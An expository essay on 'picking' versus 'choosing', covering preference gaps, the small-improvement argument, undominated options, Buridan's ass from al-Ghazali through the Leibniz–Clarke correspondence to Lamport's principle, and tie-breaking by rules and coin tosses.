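# Picking and Choosing: Selecting When Reasons Do Not Single Out One Option

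## What is picking, and when do reasons give out?

Picking is taking one option from several without preferring it to the other remaining options. A shopper who wants tomato soup and finds forty identical cans on the shelf has to pick, because she has a good reason to take a can but no reason to take one rather than another. Philosophers have argued about whether anyone can select in such a case, and whether doing so is rational, since at least the end of the eleventh century, when al-Ghazali was writing. Economists and decision theorists face the same problem because they explain what people do by what they prefer, and the shopper has no preference among the cans.

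People can face the same problem when choosing a career. In her 2014 TED talk *How To Make Hard Choices*, the philosopher Ruth Chang describes someone deciding between a job as an investment banker and a job as a graphic artist. The person weighs the excitement of the work, financial security and time to raise a family, and thinks neither job is better overall. Unlike two cans of soup, the jobs differ in almost every respect, and the differences matter a great deal to her. But like the shopper, she has reasons to rule out many worse options and no preference between the two that remain.

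### Selecting, choosing and picking

The terms "selecting", "choosing" and "picking" come from "Picking and Choosing", a 1977 paper by the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser. Selecting means taking one of several options, however one comes to take it. Choosing means selecting among options in a way "determined by the differences in one's preferences over them", in the definition that the legal scholar Cass Sunstein quotes in *Picking vs. Choosing*. Picking means selecting when there are no such differences.

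Ullmann-Margalit later restated the idea with a bowl of candies in *Opting*, an essay for the 1984/85 yearbook of the Wissenschaftskolleg in Berlin. Someone offers you a bowl of candies that you take to be identical. You may take no more than one, and you would rather have one than none. All of these conditions are needed, since you would not have to select if you could take every candy, and you could decline if you did not want any. Because choosing means selecting for a reason, and such a reason presupposes a preference, she concludes that rational choice is impossible here, although people do manage to take a candy.

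She called such decisions "small" but partly withdrew the label, because whether a decision is a case of picking depends on the balance of reasons, not the size of the stakes. A prisoner who knows that one of two unmarked doors leads out has no reason to prefer either door, even though the stakes are very high. Most picking has lower stakes, and it is common. Sunstein finds it in grocery stores, in online shopping and even in the voting booth.

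Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser defined picking for strict indifference, where the options rank exactly equal. Below, a person who takes the banker's or the artist's job without preferring it also counts as having picked it. This stretches the original usage, and it does not imply that careers and candies call for the same treatment. Ullmann-Margalit put them at opposite ends of a scale. A young person who could become either a concert pianist or a mathematician faces what she called opting, a decision that changes who the person is, cannot be taken back, and leaves a rejected alternative that stays with the person for years as a "shadow presence". Other writers draw the lines differently. *The Act of Choice* uses "choice" for what agents need when they cannot reach a judgement about what is best, and contrasts it with random picking.

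### Indifference and preference gaps

An agent weakly prefers x to y, written x ≽ y, when the agent likes x at least as much as y. Everything else can be built from this relation. For any two options there are four possibilities, depending on whether the relation holds in each direction.

| x ≽ y | y ≽ x | The agent's attitude |
| --- | --- | --- |
| yes | no | strictly prefers x (written x ≻ y) |
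| no | yes | strictly prefers y (written y ≻ x) |
| yes | yes | is indifferent (written x ~ y) |
| no | no | has a preference gap |

"Preference" without a qualifier means strict preference. An agent with even one gap has incomplete preferences. The completeness axiom in the standard theory of rational choice excludes the bottom row. *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) reports the usual defence of this axiom, which is that people make choices in the end. They do, but this does little to support completeness, because someone who takes x may have strictly preferred it, been indifferent, or had a gap and taken something because she had to.

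The two bottom rows are hard to tell apart because in both the agent prefers neither option. The decision theorist Leonard Savage discussed this difficulty in 1954 and, as *Constructive Decision Theory* recounts, chose to work with the relation "is not preferred to". That relation is complete almost by definition. Nobody strictly prefers x to y and also y to x, so of any two options at least one is not preferred to the other. But the relation can't distinguish indifference from a gap, since in both cases each option is "not preferred to" the other.

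The sweetening test distinguishes being indifferent between two options from being torn between them. It checks whether a slight improvement to one option makes the agent prefer it. A person who is indifferent between two ten-dollar notes will take whichever one comes with an extra cent. But suppose she is torn between the banking job and the artist's job, and the bank raises its offer by 500 dollars a month. She certainly prefers the improved banking job to the original, but Chang says she need not prefer it to the artist's job. Most people who imagine themselves into the case will agree that they could be just as torn as before.

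If she is still torn between A+ and B, she was never indifferent between A and B. If she had been, A and B would have ranked equally, and because she prefers A+ to A, she would also have to prefer A+ to B, which she does not. She also had no strict preference between A and B, so the gap is the only one of the table's four rows left.

Chang gave the name "Small Improvement Argument" to a version of this reasoning that concerns value rather than preference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* (2007), the version about preferences is older: Savage hinted at it in 1954, R. Duncan Luce set it out in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa, and Ronald de Sousa discussed it in 1974. The best-known example, from Joseph Raz in 1986, is a person who could succeed as either a lawyer or a clarinettist. Philosophers disagree about how to explain such cases. The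 two jobs may be incomparable, "better" may be too vague to rank them, or the jobs may stand in a fourth relation beyond better, worse and equal.

A single sweetening that fails to create a preference is enough to prove a gap, but one that succeeds does not prove indifference. This follows from the definitions in Elliott Thornley's *The Shutdown Problem*, a proposal for building artificial agents that do not resist when people switch them off. *The Shutdown Problem* counts an agent as indifferent only if every sweetening and every souring (a change for the worse) would end its lack of preference. If the lack of preference survives even one of these changes, the agent has a gap. An extra 20,000 dollars a month might well win our graduate over to the bank even though she had a gap, because the gap was not wide enough to survive a raise that large.

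A clear-headed person could have no preference between two jobs, even after one of them improves slightly. Suppose she cares about pay and about how interesting the work is, but can say only that pay deserves between 40 and 60 per cent of the weight. She prefers one job to another only if it scores higher at both ends of that range. Let banking (A) score 8 for pay and 2 for interest, and the artist's job 2 for pay and 8 for interest. With 60 per cent of the weight on pay, banking wins by 5.6 to 4.4, and with 40 per cent it loses by the same margin. Raising banking's pay score to 9 (A+) lifts its totals to 6.2 and 4.8, so she prefers A+ to A. But the artist's job still beats A+ by 5.6 to 4.8 when pay has the lower weight, so she prefers neither of those two. Banking would need a pay score above 11 to beat the artist's job on both weightings.

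Options of different kinds do not always leave a gap in an agent's preferences. Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, notes that someone who loves bananas and hates apples has no trouble choosing between them, even if the two fruits are hard to measure in a common unit. Trading one good against another does not by itself create a gap either. In an example from *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025), a consumer is indifferent between three apples with four oranges and one apple with seven oranges. Whether there is a gap depends on the agent's preferences over whole bundles.

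### Undominated and optimal options

Gaps make it necessary to separate two ideas that ordinary talk of "the best option" runs together. An option is optimal if the agent ranks it at least as high as every available option. It is undominated if there is no available option that she prefers to it. (Economists, Amartya Sen among them, usually say "maximal" for undominated.) In the notation of Gray, in *Optimization and Maximization*, a set of university lecture slides on Sen's view, the undominated options in a menu S are

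M(S, ≻) = {x ∈ S | for all y ∈ S: y ⊁ x},

that is, every x in S such that the agent prefers nothing in S to it.

Suppose the graduate now has all three offers: A, A+ and B. She prefers A+ to A because it is the same job with more money, so A is dominated. A+ and B are undominated, since she prefers no other offer to either of them. But neither is optimal, because she would have to like an optimal offer at least as much as every alternative, and she neither likes A+ at least as much as B nor likes B at least as much as A+. If her rule is to take an optimal option, there is no offer she can take. Gray sets his students the same puzzle with higher stakes, using a human life saved, a cash prize and a slightly larger cash prize.

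Two plain ten-dollar notes, by contrast, are both undominated and optimal. When preferences are complete and transitive (so that preferring x to y and y to z means preferring x to z), the undominated options and the optimal ones are always the same.

If the menu contains only A and B, A is undominated and she may take it. Adding A+ means she may no longer take A, though nothing about A or B has changed. Her lack of preference is also not transitive, since she has no preference between A and B or between B and A+, yet she prefers A+ to A. It therefore can't be indifference, which is transitive. This causes no difficulty when she selects only once, but it matters a good deal when she selects several times in a row.

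Sen argues that reasoned choice requires only an undominated option. In his example, Ashraf can stop a terrorist group either from destroying the ancient city of Nineveh, which would kill nobody, or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but he cannot do both. Ashraf has thought as hard as he can and still cannot rank the two outcomes, even as equally bad. But he can rank both above the destruction of all of Iraq. So he has enough reason to settle for either one and no reason to settle for anything worse. Johan Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) states the same idea formally as the Maximization Rule, which says that an agent may rationally choose an option if and only if she prefers no feasible option to it.

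### Ties, gaps and comparisons that cost too much

Reasons can give out because the options tie. Exact duplicates are rare, but options can tie without being identical. As Pettigrew notes in a review of *Normal Rationality*, a collection of Ullmann-Margalit's essays, the differences an agent knows about may be irrelevant to what she wants, and she may not know about the relevant ones. For example, two soup cans have different serial numbers, which don't matter to the shopper. One can may also hold a gram more soup, but she can't see that difference.

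Reasons can also give out because the agent cannot rank the options, as with the two jobs. Sen calls this incompleteness "assertive" when it is the conclusion of the reasoning, not a sign that the reasoning stopped short. On this view, Ashraf has finished deliberating and concluded that neither outcome ranks at least as high as the other.

Sometimes an agent could find out which option is better, but the effort isn't worth it. A traveller comparing twenty hotels could spend an evening reading reviews and might find one that is only slightly better, so it makes sense for her to take any of the decent ones. In other cases the agent lacks time. In *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, Sen (1997) uses the term "decisional inescapability" for the fact that people may have to choose before they have finished judging. He calls a ranking with gaps of this sort "tentatively" incomplete. He reads the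 story of Buridan's ass, which starves between two haystacks, this way too. He thinks one stack was very likely bigger and the animal could not work out which. Most people tell the story with equal stacks, which makes it a tie.

These cases can be difficult for the person choosing to tell apart. Chang recalls being unable to decide between philosophy and law after college. She assumed that one career had to be better and that she just could not see which, so she took the safe one and became a lawyer. She now thinks the assumption was wrong, and that the choice would have been hard even with full information about both lives. If she is right, her case differs from the traveller's, because more information would help the traveller decide. It might also help the shopper, if one can turned out to be past its date.

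### Rationality, and what picks reveal

Philosophers disagree about whether picking is rational. Sen thinks a donkey between two haystacks would plainly do better to go for either one than to starve. But what is permissible with haystacks may not be permissible with careers, and Chang considers it a mistake to settle careers or marriages by flipping a coin. The debate continues, and *Choosing, Picking, and Reason to Choose* (2025) examines cases in which there are reasons for each option but comparing them does not settle which to take.

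The other dispute is whether picks reveal preferences, or even create them. Suppose the shopper always takes the left-hand can. Pettigrew points to a footnote in which Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser deny that this shows a preference for left-hand cans. They say she formed the habit because she was indifferent and wanted to get on with her shopping. Whether they are right depends on what a preference is. *The Shutdown Problem* uses the word as shorthand for reliable choice, so by its definition she prefers the left-hand can. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson takes a preference to be a disposition to rank the options mentally when comparing them, and she has no such disposition here. A one-cent discount on a can further to the right would help show whether she is indifferent.

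A stranger possibility is that people can create reasons. Chang holds that when neither option is better, a person can commit herself to one and so give herself a new reason for it. If so, someone could sign with the bank while preferring neither job, and a year later sincerely prefer banking, partly because she signed.

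## Can anyone act when nothing favours one option over another?

The puzzle first appears in Aristotle's *On the Heavens*, as a comparison in an argument about why the earth stays where it is. Anaximander had held that the earth stays at the centre because it stands in the same relation to every edge of the cosmos, so there is no more reason for it to move one way than another. Aristotle thought this ingenious but false. He likened it to the claim that a man who is very hungry and equally thirsty, standing equally far from food and drink, must stay where he is. His main objection was that the argument would keep anything at the centre, including fire, which in fact moves outwards. He concluded that the earth stays there because of the nature of earth, not because all directions are alike.

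Aristotle seems to take it for granted that the man would eat, and doesn't ask how he manages to. The question became serious when theologians imagined God in the same position.

### Al-Ghazali's dates

Al-Ghazali wrote *The Incoherence of the Philosophers* in the 1090s against Avicenna and other followers of Aristotle, who held that the world has always existed. One of their arguments was that if God had created the world at some moment, he would have had to single out that moment from others exactly like it, and nothing could have led him to do so. Al-Ghazali answered that a will can do this, because a will is a capacity to distinguish one thing from another just like it.

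Al-Ghazali's opponents called this a contradiction, since nothing distinguishes two things that are alike. He replied with the example of a man who looks longingly at two dates and can take only one. Neither date is nearer, riper, easier to reach or better in any other way. Anyone who denies that the man can simply take one must say either that such equality could never arise or that he would stand there gazing for ever. Al-Ghazali thought both absurd. He added that the philosophers' own astronomy relied on selection among equals. They believed that the outermost sphere of the heavens turns from east to west, though nothing about a uniform sphere favours that direction over the reverse, or makes one pair of opposite points better suited than another to be its poles.

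Averroes, writing in Muslim Spain about 1180, answered in *The Incoherence of the Incoherence*. He agreed that the man takes a date but denied that he distinguishes like from like. The man compares having a date with going without, and he has an obvious reason to prefer having one. Either date gives him what he wanted.

Averroes is surely right about what the man has reason to do, but wanting a date doesn't explain why he took one and not the other. Al-Ghazali saw that this needed explaining, though his explanation is thin. He says that the will has the power to distinguish like from like, which names an ability the man evidently has without saying how it works. His example is more convincing. Hardly anyone can believe that the man would gaze at the dates for ever, and this is good evidence that people can pick. It is weaker evidence that God can, because a man's arms tire, his eyes wander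 and he favours one hand, and any of these might lead him to one date without giving him a reason to take it.

### Buridan, who had no ass

Jean Buridan, who taught in Paris in the fourteenth century, held that the will follows the intellect's judgement about which option is better. In his view, the will is still free to put off acting while the intellect looks into the matter further. If the intellect judges two options equal, the will cannot break the deadlock and can only wait until circumstances change or the person learns something new.

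Buridan's surviving works do not mention the donkey named after him, which critics probably invented to make fun of his theory. His own examples were a traveller with two roads to the same destination and, in a commentary on the passage from Aristotle, a dog between two portions of food. Strickland, in *God's problem of multiple choice*, lists the traveller among the historical versions of the puzzle. Odorowski (2025), in *Leibniz i Clarke*, credits Pierre Bayle's dictionary of 1697 with linking the ass to Buridan's moral philosophy, although Spinoza had used the name decades earlier. Waiting makes sense for the traveller, who may hear that one of the roads has flooded, but not for a starving donkey with nothing left to find out.

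In the *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza accepts the conclusion that a man perfectly balanced between food and drink, feeling only hunger and thirst, would die of both. He says he doesn't know whether to call such a man an ass rather than a man, just as he doesn't know what to call a man who hangs himself.

### Leibniz and the principle of sufficient reason

Leibniz gave the puzzle its most systematic treatment because the principle of sufficient reason, which was central to his philosophy, seemed to make picking impossible. The principle holds that there is a reason why everything is as it is and not otherwise. His favourite illustration, taken from Archimedes, was a perfectly symmetrical balance with equal weights in its two pans. Nothing moves, because there is no reason why one side should go down and not the other.

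Leibniz discussed the ass in his *Theodicy* of 1710. He argued that it could never be perfectly balanced between its options, because a vertical plane running lengthwise through the middle of the animal would have to divide the whole universe into two matching halves. Neither the stars nor the ass's own organs are arranged like that, so something inside or outside the ass will always send it one way, even if nobody can detect what. He also held that if the case were possible, the ass would starve. Strickland quotes a more general statement of the same view, in which Leibniz says that as long as a will inclines equally to both sides, "no act will follow".

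Leibniz applied the first answer to people too. When you walk out of a room, you put one foot first without thinking about it. He held that many small movements in and around you, most of them unnoticed, settle which foot it is. He didn't think that feeling free of such influences showed that we are. A magnetic needle that enjoyed pointing north, he wrote, would suppose that it turned by itself, because it would not know about the magnetic matter moving it. He also held that you can't show that you act without a reason by acting on a whim, because the pleasure of proving that you can is then a reason.

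Leibniz scorned attempts to exempt the will. The Jesuit theologian Luis de Molina and his followers held that a free cause can determine itself when nothing inclines it either way. Leibniz thought this claim was empty, and he would presumably have thought the same of the power al-Ghazali described to distinguish like from like.

Leibniz's explanation for the ass, that its internal organs are asymmetrical, cannot apply to God, who has no organs. His fullest account of God's case comes from the last year of his life, in a dispute with Samuel Clarke, an English clergyman and ally of Isaac Newton. They corresponded through Caroline, Princess of Wales, and Clarke published their papers in 1717. In the *Exchange of papers between Leibniz and Clarke*, a modernised English version, Leibniz maintains that when two incompatible things are equally good, and neither has any advantage even in combination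 with other things, God will produce neither.

This principle implies that if two possible worlds had tied for best, God would have created nothing. Leibniz accepted this and argued that, since there is a world, there must have been a single best one. As Strickland points out, Richard Swinburne, John Mackie and several other philosophers think that if there is an upper limit to how good a world can be, more than one world probably reaches it. The young Kant noticed that in that case no world would be the best, since each of those at the top would have an equal. Leibniz gives no independent reason for thinking that such ties can't happen. He infers that there was no tie from the fact that God acted, which follows only if God cannot pick between equally good worlds.

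### Clarke's reply

Clarke said he accepted the principle of sufficient reason, which holds that nothing exists without a sufficient reason why it exists and why it is this way rather than another. But he said that the reason is often simply God's will. For example, if two particles of matter are exactly alike, nothing could favour putting one here and the other there over the reverse, because all places are alike. Yet God put the particles somewhere. Clarke argued that if God could not do this without a prior cause moving him to do it, he would have no more power of choice than a pair of scales.

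Leibniz replied that Clarke accepted the principle in words but denied it in fact. He also thought the example helped his own side. Newton and Clarke believed that space is a real thing that exists whether or not it contains bodies. If so, God could have created the same universe with east and west exchanged, and would have had no reason to prefer either version. Since Leibniz held that God does nothing without a reason, he concluded that space is only the order in which bodies stand to one another, and that the two supposed versions are the same universe.

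That answers the case of the turned-around universe, but not the case of the particles. Clarke saw this and imagined three exactly similar particles in a row. God can place them in the order a, b, c or in the reverse order, and these orders differ even if space is nothing but the order of bodies. This time Leibniz answered that God would not place such particles in any order because he would never make them, since no two things in nature are exactly alike. Leibniz told a story about a friend who disagreed. Princess Sophia challenged the friend to find two identical leaves in the garden at Herrenhausen, and the friend searched for a long time without finding any.

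Even if Leibniz was right that no two leaves are exactly alike, the story does little for his case, because two leaves, like two soup cans, can differ and still be equally good. A person who wanted a bookmark would have no reason to take one leaf over another, even though a microscope would reveal many differences between them. Leibniz's rule concerns things that are *equally good*, so to show that God never faces a tie, he would have to show that every difference makes something better or worse, not just that there are always differences.

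The dispute centred on the comparison with a balance, which Clarke thought was a bad one. He argued that a balance is passive, so nothing moves it when the weights are equal, whereas a thinking being can move itself, sometimes on strong motives, sometimes on weak ones, and sometimes when the options are entirely indifferent. Even then, there may be a very good reason to act. God may have excellent reasons for there to be two identical cubes of matter, but the cubes must stand one way round or the other.

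This repeats Averroes's idea and adds what was missing from it. God has reasons to create the cubes, and God's power of acting settles what those reasons leave undecided.

Leibniz replied in his fifth and last paper that active things need a sufficient reason for acting, just as passive things need one for being acted on. Equal weights on a balance, for instance, do not act. He also objected that Clarke had separated the mind from its motives, as if they pushed on it from outside and it could accept or refuse them. For Leibniz, a person's motives are all of her dispositions to act, including both her reasons and the inclinations left by passions and earlier impressions. If the mind went against the stronger motive, or moved without one, it would be acting otherwise than it was disposed to act, which made no sense to him.

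His third answer, which bears most directly on picking, is that a reason for acting is never sufficient if it leaves open exactly how to act. Nobody can create cubes in general, because every act is a particular event with its own place and manner. Whatever justifies the act must therefore justify those details too.

But a reason can favour doing something without favouring any one way of doing it. A man who has to post a letter today and passes two postboxes side by side has a good reason to use one of them. He uses the left-hand box. His act was a particular event, as Leibniz says, but it doesn't follow that his reason was equally particular. Leibniz partly concedes this later in the same paper, where he writes that human beings may decide on something and then be perplexed about the means, the place and the circumstances. He attributes this to their being limited creatures, and says that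 God never decides on an end without deciding on all the details at once. So even if the argument works, it applies only to a mind whose decisions are always complete, and not to the man with the letter.

In his last reply, Clarke accused Leibniz of assuming what he had to prove. Clarke said that Leibniz's only reason for thinking God could not wisely make two pieces of matter exactly alike was that, if God did, the principle of sufficient reason as Leibniz understood it would be false. The complaint is fair. Leibniz never answered it, since he died about two weeks after Clarke wrote it.

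Leibniz and Clarke may have misplaced their disagreement. Grover (1996), in *West or Best?*, asks whether the principle of sufficient reason prevents God from picking, or whether Leibniz also needs the principle that God acts only for the sake of what is best. If God needs only some reason or other, Clarke can easily reply that God could adopt what Grover calls a "Principle of the West" and create the universe that faces west because it faces west. Only the requirement that the reason be an advantage rules this out. Many scholars, including Nicholas Rescher, treat the two principles as independent. Grover thinks this reading must be wrong if we take Leibniz at his word, because Leibniz consistently presents the argument as resting on sufficient reason alone. In that case, a "sufficient reason" for God's choice already meant, for Leibniz, a reason that makes one option better.

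The Principle of the West is what we would now call a tie-breaking rule. Leibniz could have replied that God would have a reason to adopt some rule but no reason to favour west over east, so God would have to pick a rule before he could use it to avoid picking.

### Causes and reasons

Much of the trouble comes from the word "reason", which covers two different claims.

- **The claim about causes:** whenever one thing happens and another could have happened instead, something explains why the first happened and not the second.
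- **The claim about reasons:** whenever an agent does one thing and could have done another, the agent had a reason that favoured the first over the second.

The claim about causes and the claim about reasons can each be false while the other is true. Suppose the shopper takes the left-hand can because her right shoulder is stiff, though she hasn't noticed the stiffness. Her choice has a cause, so the claim about causes holds, but she had no reason to prefer that can, so the claim about reasons is false. Now suppose she uses a device to monitor a radioactive atom, and takes the left-hand can if the atom decays within a minute. On the usual reading of quantum mechanics, nothing determines whether the atom will decay in that time. The claim about causes is then false, although she still had a good reason to take a can.

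Leibniz's remarks about the balance support only the first of these claims. A symmetrical balance with equal weights stays still because nothing causes it to tip. The ass would be stuck for the same reason only if it were symmetrical too, and Leibniz insisted that it isn't. So if the claim about causes is right, a donkey or a shopper will still move, and an observer who knew enough could explain why they went the way they did. Leibniz says that God or an angel could always explain the course a man took in this way, even when the man couldn't.

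The claim about reasons would leave the shopper stuck, but Leibniz supports it only with the argument that particular acts need particular reasons. He doesn't notice that he needs more, because he uses "motive" for every disposition that moves a person, whether or not it counts in favour of anything. A stiff shoulder can supply a motive in that sense, so the two claims are almost the same. They differ if a reason has to count in favour of an option, as is usually understood, and his theory of small unnoticed influences then describes how picking works.

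Anything that causes God to act, as Leibniz conceives him, is also a reason he has. God has no stiff shoulder and no influences he is unaware of. Nothing outside him determines him, and what determines him from within is his wisdom. So if he has no reason to prefer one option, nothing can cause him to choose it over the others. This explains why Leibniz could accept that a person has no reason for putting one foot through the door first, yet insist that God would need a reason to arrange three particles in a particular order. It also means that a person can accept what Leibniz says about God, and the claim about causes, and still believe that human beings pick.

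Clarke could have simply denied the claim about reasons, but he also thought that an agent would not be free if anything prior to the agent's own act settled which option the agent took. So he held that the will settles the matter by itself, which commits him to there being no explanation of why the agent took one option rather than another. Leibniz said that such an act would be mere chance, like the uncaused swerve that Epicurus attributed to atoms. Clarke replied that the two could not be less alike, since chance involves no will or thought.

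He is right that there is thought behind the decision to make the cubes, but no thought bears on which cube goes where, and in that respect the act does look like chance. Leibniz thought a God who acted like that would be a God "only in name", but this seems a problem only for someone defending a theory of divine perfection. The shopper has decided that any of the forty cans will do, so if chance settles which one she gets, it does so within limits she has set.

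### Lamport's principle

The computer scientist Leslie Lamport came to the problem through arbiters, the computer circuits that decide which of two signals arrived first. When the signals arrive almost together, an arbiter can remain undecided for longer than the rest of the machine can wait. In "Buridan's Principle", written in 1984 and published in 2012, Lamport argued that the same problem arises outside circuits. If a decision has separate possible outcomes, such as left or right, and depends on something that varies continuously, such as distance, then no mechanism can be guaranteed to make it within a fixed time.

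His argument uses the ass. Put one bale of hay at position 0 on a line and another at position 1. Write A<sub>t</sub>(x) for the place where an ass that starts at x will be after time t. An ass that starts at a bale stays there and eats, so

A<sub>t</sub>(0) = 0 and A<sub>t</sub>(1) = 1.

Now assume that the physical world behaves continuously, so that a small enough change in where the ass starts makes only a small change in where it is at time t. Then A<sub>t</sub> is a continuous function of x. A continuous function that is 0 at one end and 1 at the other must take every value in between, so for some starting point x the ass is exactly halfway between the bales at time t. If t is the time the ass takes to starve, an ass that starts at that x will starve halfway between the bales.

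The proof does not require the ass to be in perfect balance. If an ass that starts at x is halfway between the bales at time t, then one that starts close enough to x is also still between them at t. So there is a range of starting points, however small, from which the ass starves. This weakens Leibniz's first answer, that the ass is safe because the universe is never exactly symmetrical, since an ass that starts slightly off balance may still not reach the hay in time.

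The stretch can be extremely short, depending on the mechanism. Imagine an ass between two bales two metres apart. It drifts towards the nearer one, and its distance from the midpoint doubles every second. If it starts a millimetre off centre, it reaches a bale in about ten seconds. From a thousandth of a millimetre it takes about twenty seconds, and from a millionth of a millimetre about thirty. If it is equally likely to start anywhere between the bales, the chance that it has not reached one after thirty seconds is roughly one in a billion. Engineers manage the arbiter problem in much the same way, by allowing enough time to make a failure very unlikely.

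The conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. For every deadline there is a starting point from which the ass misses it, but that point may be different for each deadline. So the argument as Lamport gives it does not show that an ass would stand there for ever, the outcome al-Ghazali found incredible.

A tie-breaking rule, such as going left if the bales are equally near, doesn't remove the problem. The ass still has to tell "equally near" from "the right one is slightly nearer", which is another decision between separate outcomes that depends on a continuous distance. Suppose it goes left unless the right-hand bale is at least ten centimetres nearer. It now sets off promptly from the midpoint, but it may get stuck near the place where the right-hand bale is ten centimetres nearer. The same problem arises if the ass tosses a coin only when it can't decide, because it must first decide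 whether it is able to decide.

An ass that always goes left, however, never gets stuck, wherever it starts, because it doesn't compare distances. Lamport's proof doesn't apply to it, since this ass would walk away from the right-hand bale even if it started there. A shopper who reaches for the left-hand can without looking at the others doesn't get stuck either. But she may have had to judge beforehand that the cans weren't worth comparing, and that judgement could in principle have delayed her.

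This partly vindicates Buridan. He thought that a will that follows the intellect's comparison could be left waiting, and it could if minds work by continuous physical processes. Clarke's view that an agent can always act between equal options would then need qualifying, at least where the agent is sensitive to how the options compare and has limited time. Clarke would have rejected the assumption that minds work this way, because he believed that a mind starts motions that no earlier state of matter causes. Such a power need not vary smoothly with the position of the hay.

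The principle does not settle the question of rationality, because its proof does not involve reasons or preferences. The delays it describes can occur even without a tie, as with the ass that hesitates at the ten-centimetre mark although it is plainly nearer to one bale. In another of Lamport's examples, a driver at a railway crossing must judge whether there is time to cross before the train arrives. The driver has an excellent reason to wait if the train is close and a fair reason to go if it is far away, and waiting is the safe choice when in doubt. There is still some distance between close and far away at which the driver takes too long to decide.

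## How can someone select without a preference?

Al-Ghazali explained picking by attributing to the will a special power to distinguish like from like, and Clarke by attributing to the mind a power to move itself. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser wanted an explanation that needs no special power. In "Picking and Choosing", they argue that people pick all the time, and that a shopper picking a can needs little more than for their attention to settle on one before the others.

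Some people deny that picking ever happens. They think every selection shows a preference, so if the shopper freely took one can and left thirty-nine, she must have liked something about it, even if she couldn't say what. Leibniz's view that no two things are exactly alike seems to support them, because it means there is always some difference the preference could be based on.

The reply rests on a point Pettigrew takes from the paper, that differences can be irrelevant or unknown. A difference gives the shopper a preference only if she believes it exists and cares about it. A dent in a can may meet both conditions, but a serial number or an unseen gram of soup does not. Forty cans could differ in a thousand ways without any difference meeting both conditions, so Leibniz could be right about the cans and the shopper could still have no preference among them.

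Someone could still insist that taking a can is the same as preferring it. Picking would then be impossible by definition, but the preference could no longer explain the selection, because "she took it because she preferred it" would mean only "she took it because she took it."

### Choosing the type and picking the token

Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser point out that mass production lets us choose the type but only pick the token, meaning the particular copy. A shopper may have excellent reasons to prefer tomato soup to mushroom, and a small can to a large one, but those reasons don't favor any one small can of tomato soup over another. Manufacturers help bring this about through quality control, which is meant to ensure that no can of a given type is worth preferring to another.

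The point at which a shopper stops choosing and starts picking depends on the shopper as well as the product. A collector looking for a misprinted label chooses a single can, but someone happy with any soup has to pick even the flavour.

In the 1977 account, the shopper's attention happens to settle on one can. Because no other can attracts her more, she has no reason to look further, and she takes the one she is looking at. She never has to compare two identical cans and decide in favour of one, the step that al-Ghazali's opponents called a contradiction. Strickland quotes a much older version of the idea from Simplicius, an ancient commentator on Aristotle: "Whatever happens first we choose first".

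Strickland doubts that a will can make an arbitrary selection unaided. Either the agent is acting on reasons she barely notices, and is therefore choosing, or she is acting on no reasons, which he finds hardly intelligible and in any case irrational. A third possibility is that something other than a reason directs her attention, much as a stiff shoulder can direct her hand. Perhaps her eyes went to a can because it stood at face height or caught the light.

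The account is less convincing when there are only two options and the shopper keeps looking from one to the other. Her attention settles on each in turn, so something else has to stop the alternation. Boredom usually does, but if Lamport is right, nothing guarantees that it will by any given deadline.

### Deciding in advance how to pick

People who repeatedly face the same tie can settle it in advance. Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser's example is the shopper who always takes the left-hand can. She has made a second-order decision, a decision about how to make decisions. In *Second-Order Decisions*, Sunstein (2023) describes such decisions as strategies for avoiding ordinary decision-making situations. His list includes rules, routines, small reversible steps, delegation and picking itself. He thinks people should try to minimise the total of the burdens of deciding and the harms from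 error, though he warns that no simple scale measures them all together.

Any can of soup will do, so she risks no more by taking one than another. Only the effort of deciding matters, so the best rule is the one that takes the least effort. This is probably why she favours one side and doesn't randomise, as Pettigrew suggests, since tossing a coin takes more effort than reaching out a hand.

She has to pick the rule itself, like a God who adopts the Principle of the West, unless something about her arm or the shelf gives her a reason to prefer the left. But she only has to pick the rule once, and it saves her hundreds of later picks.

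Some second-order decisions about how to break ties have good reasons behind them. One of Ullmann-Margalit's later essays treats the presumption of innocence this way. When the evidence for and against a defendant is evenly balanced, the court still has to reach a verdict. Pettigrew explains that courts need a rule because it would be unjust to let each judge break the tie haphazardly, and that the rule should be to acquit because we would rather acquit a guilty person than convict an innocent one. Pettigrew also compares the left-hand can to the British norm of driving on the left. Drivers have an overwhelming reason to all follow the same rule, but little reason to prefer the left to the right.

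Sunstein classes rules and routines as strategies that take a lot of thought beforehand and little on the spot, whereas picking takes little thought at either stage. The rule of taking the left-hand can doesn't fit this scheme well, because adopting it takes almost no thought. Adopting a rule takes thought when it matters which rule it is.

### Why a coin cannot replace picking

An obvious way to avoid picking is to toss a coin. Suppose the shopper has narrowed her options to two cans and decides to take the left one on heads and the right one on tails. If the coin lands heads, she has a reason to take the left can, so she seems to be choosing rather than picking.

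Ullmann-Margalit and Morgenbesser object that someone who tosses a coin to select between two cans must first pick which can to match with heads, and nothing favours one matching over the other. With a fair coin, either matching gives each can a chance of one in two. With a coin that lands heads 60 per cent of the time, one matching gives the left-hand can a 60 per cent chance and the other gives it 40 per cent, but since she doesn't care which can she gets, she doesn't care which matching she uses. She could toss a second coin to settle the matching, but then she would have to match the sides of that coin with the two possible matchings. However many coins she adds, she must still pick the matching for the last one without a coin.

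Strickland finds the same objection in Leibniz, who noted that there would have to be a reason for assigning heads to one option and tails to the other. The social theorist Jon Elster applies the objection to lotteries in general, in a lecture on the Tanner Lectures website (2024). He says that people who want to use a lottery have to decide to hold it and also decide which outcome will stand for which action. At some stage they must make the second decision by picking.

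Tossing a coin can help even though people must still pick who is heads, because they may not care which side they get. One of Elster's examples is a divorcing couple who agree to toss a coin for custody of a child. Each parent cares enormously about who gets custody and wouldn't let the other decide, but neither minds who is heads.

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher, whose essay "Choice Without Preference" traces the history of Buridan's ass, saw the matching problem and tried to solve it with what he called convenience. The agent can take whichever option someone mentions first, because nothing in the puzzle suggests that the order isn't random. Rescher insisted that the agent must do this as a policy. He thought "I always take the first" was a reasonable defence of a selection, but "it seemed the thing to do this time" was not. Strickland replies that the agent could equally well have a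 policy of taking the last-mentioned option, so adopting the policy itself involves a pick.

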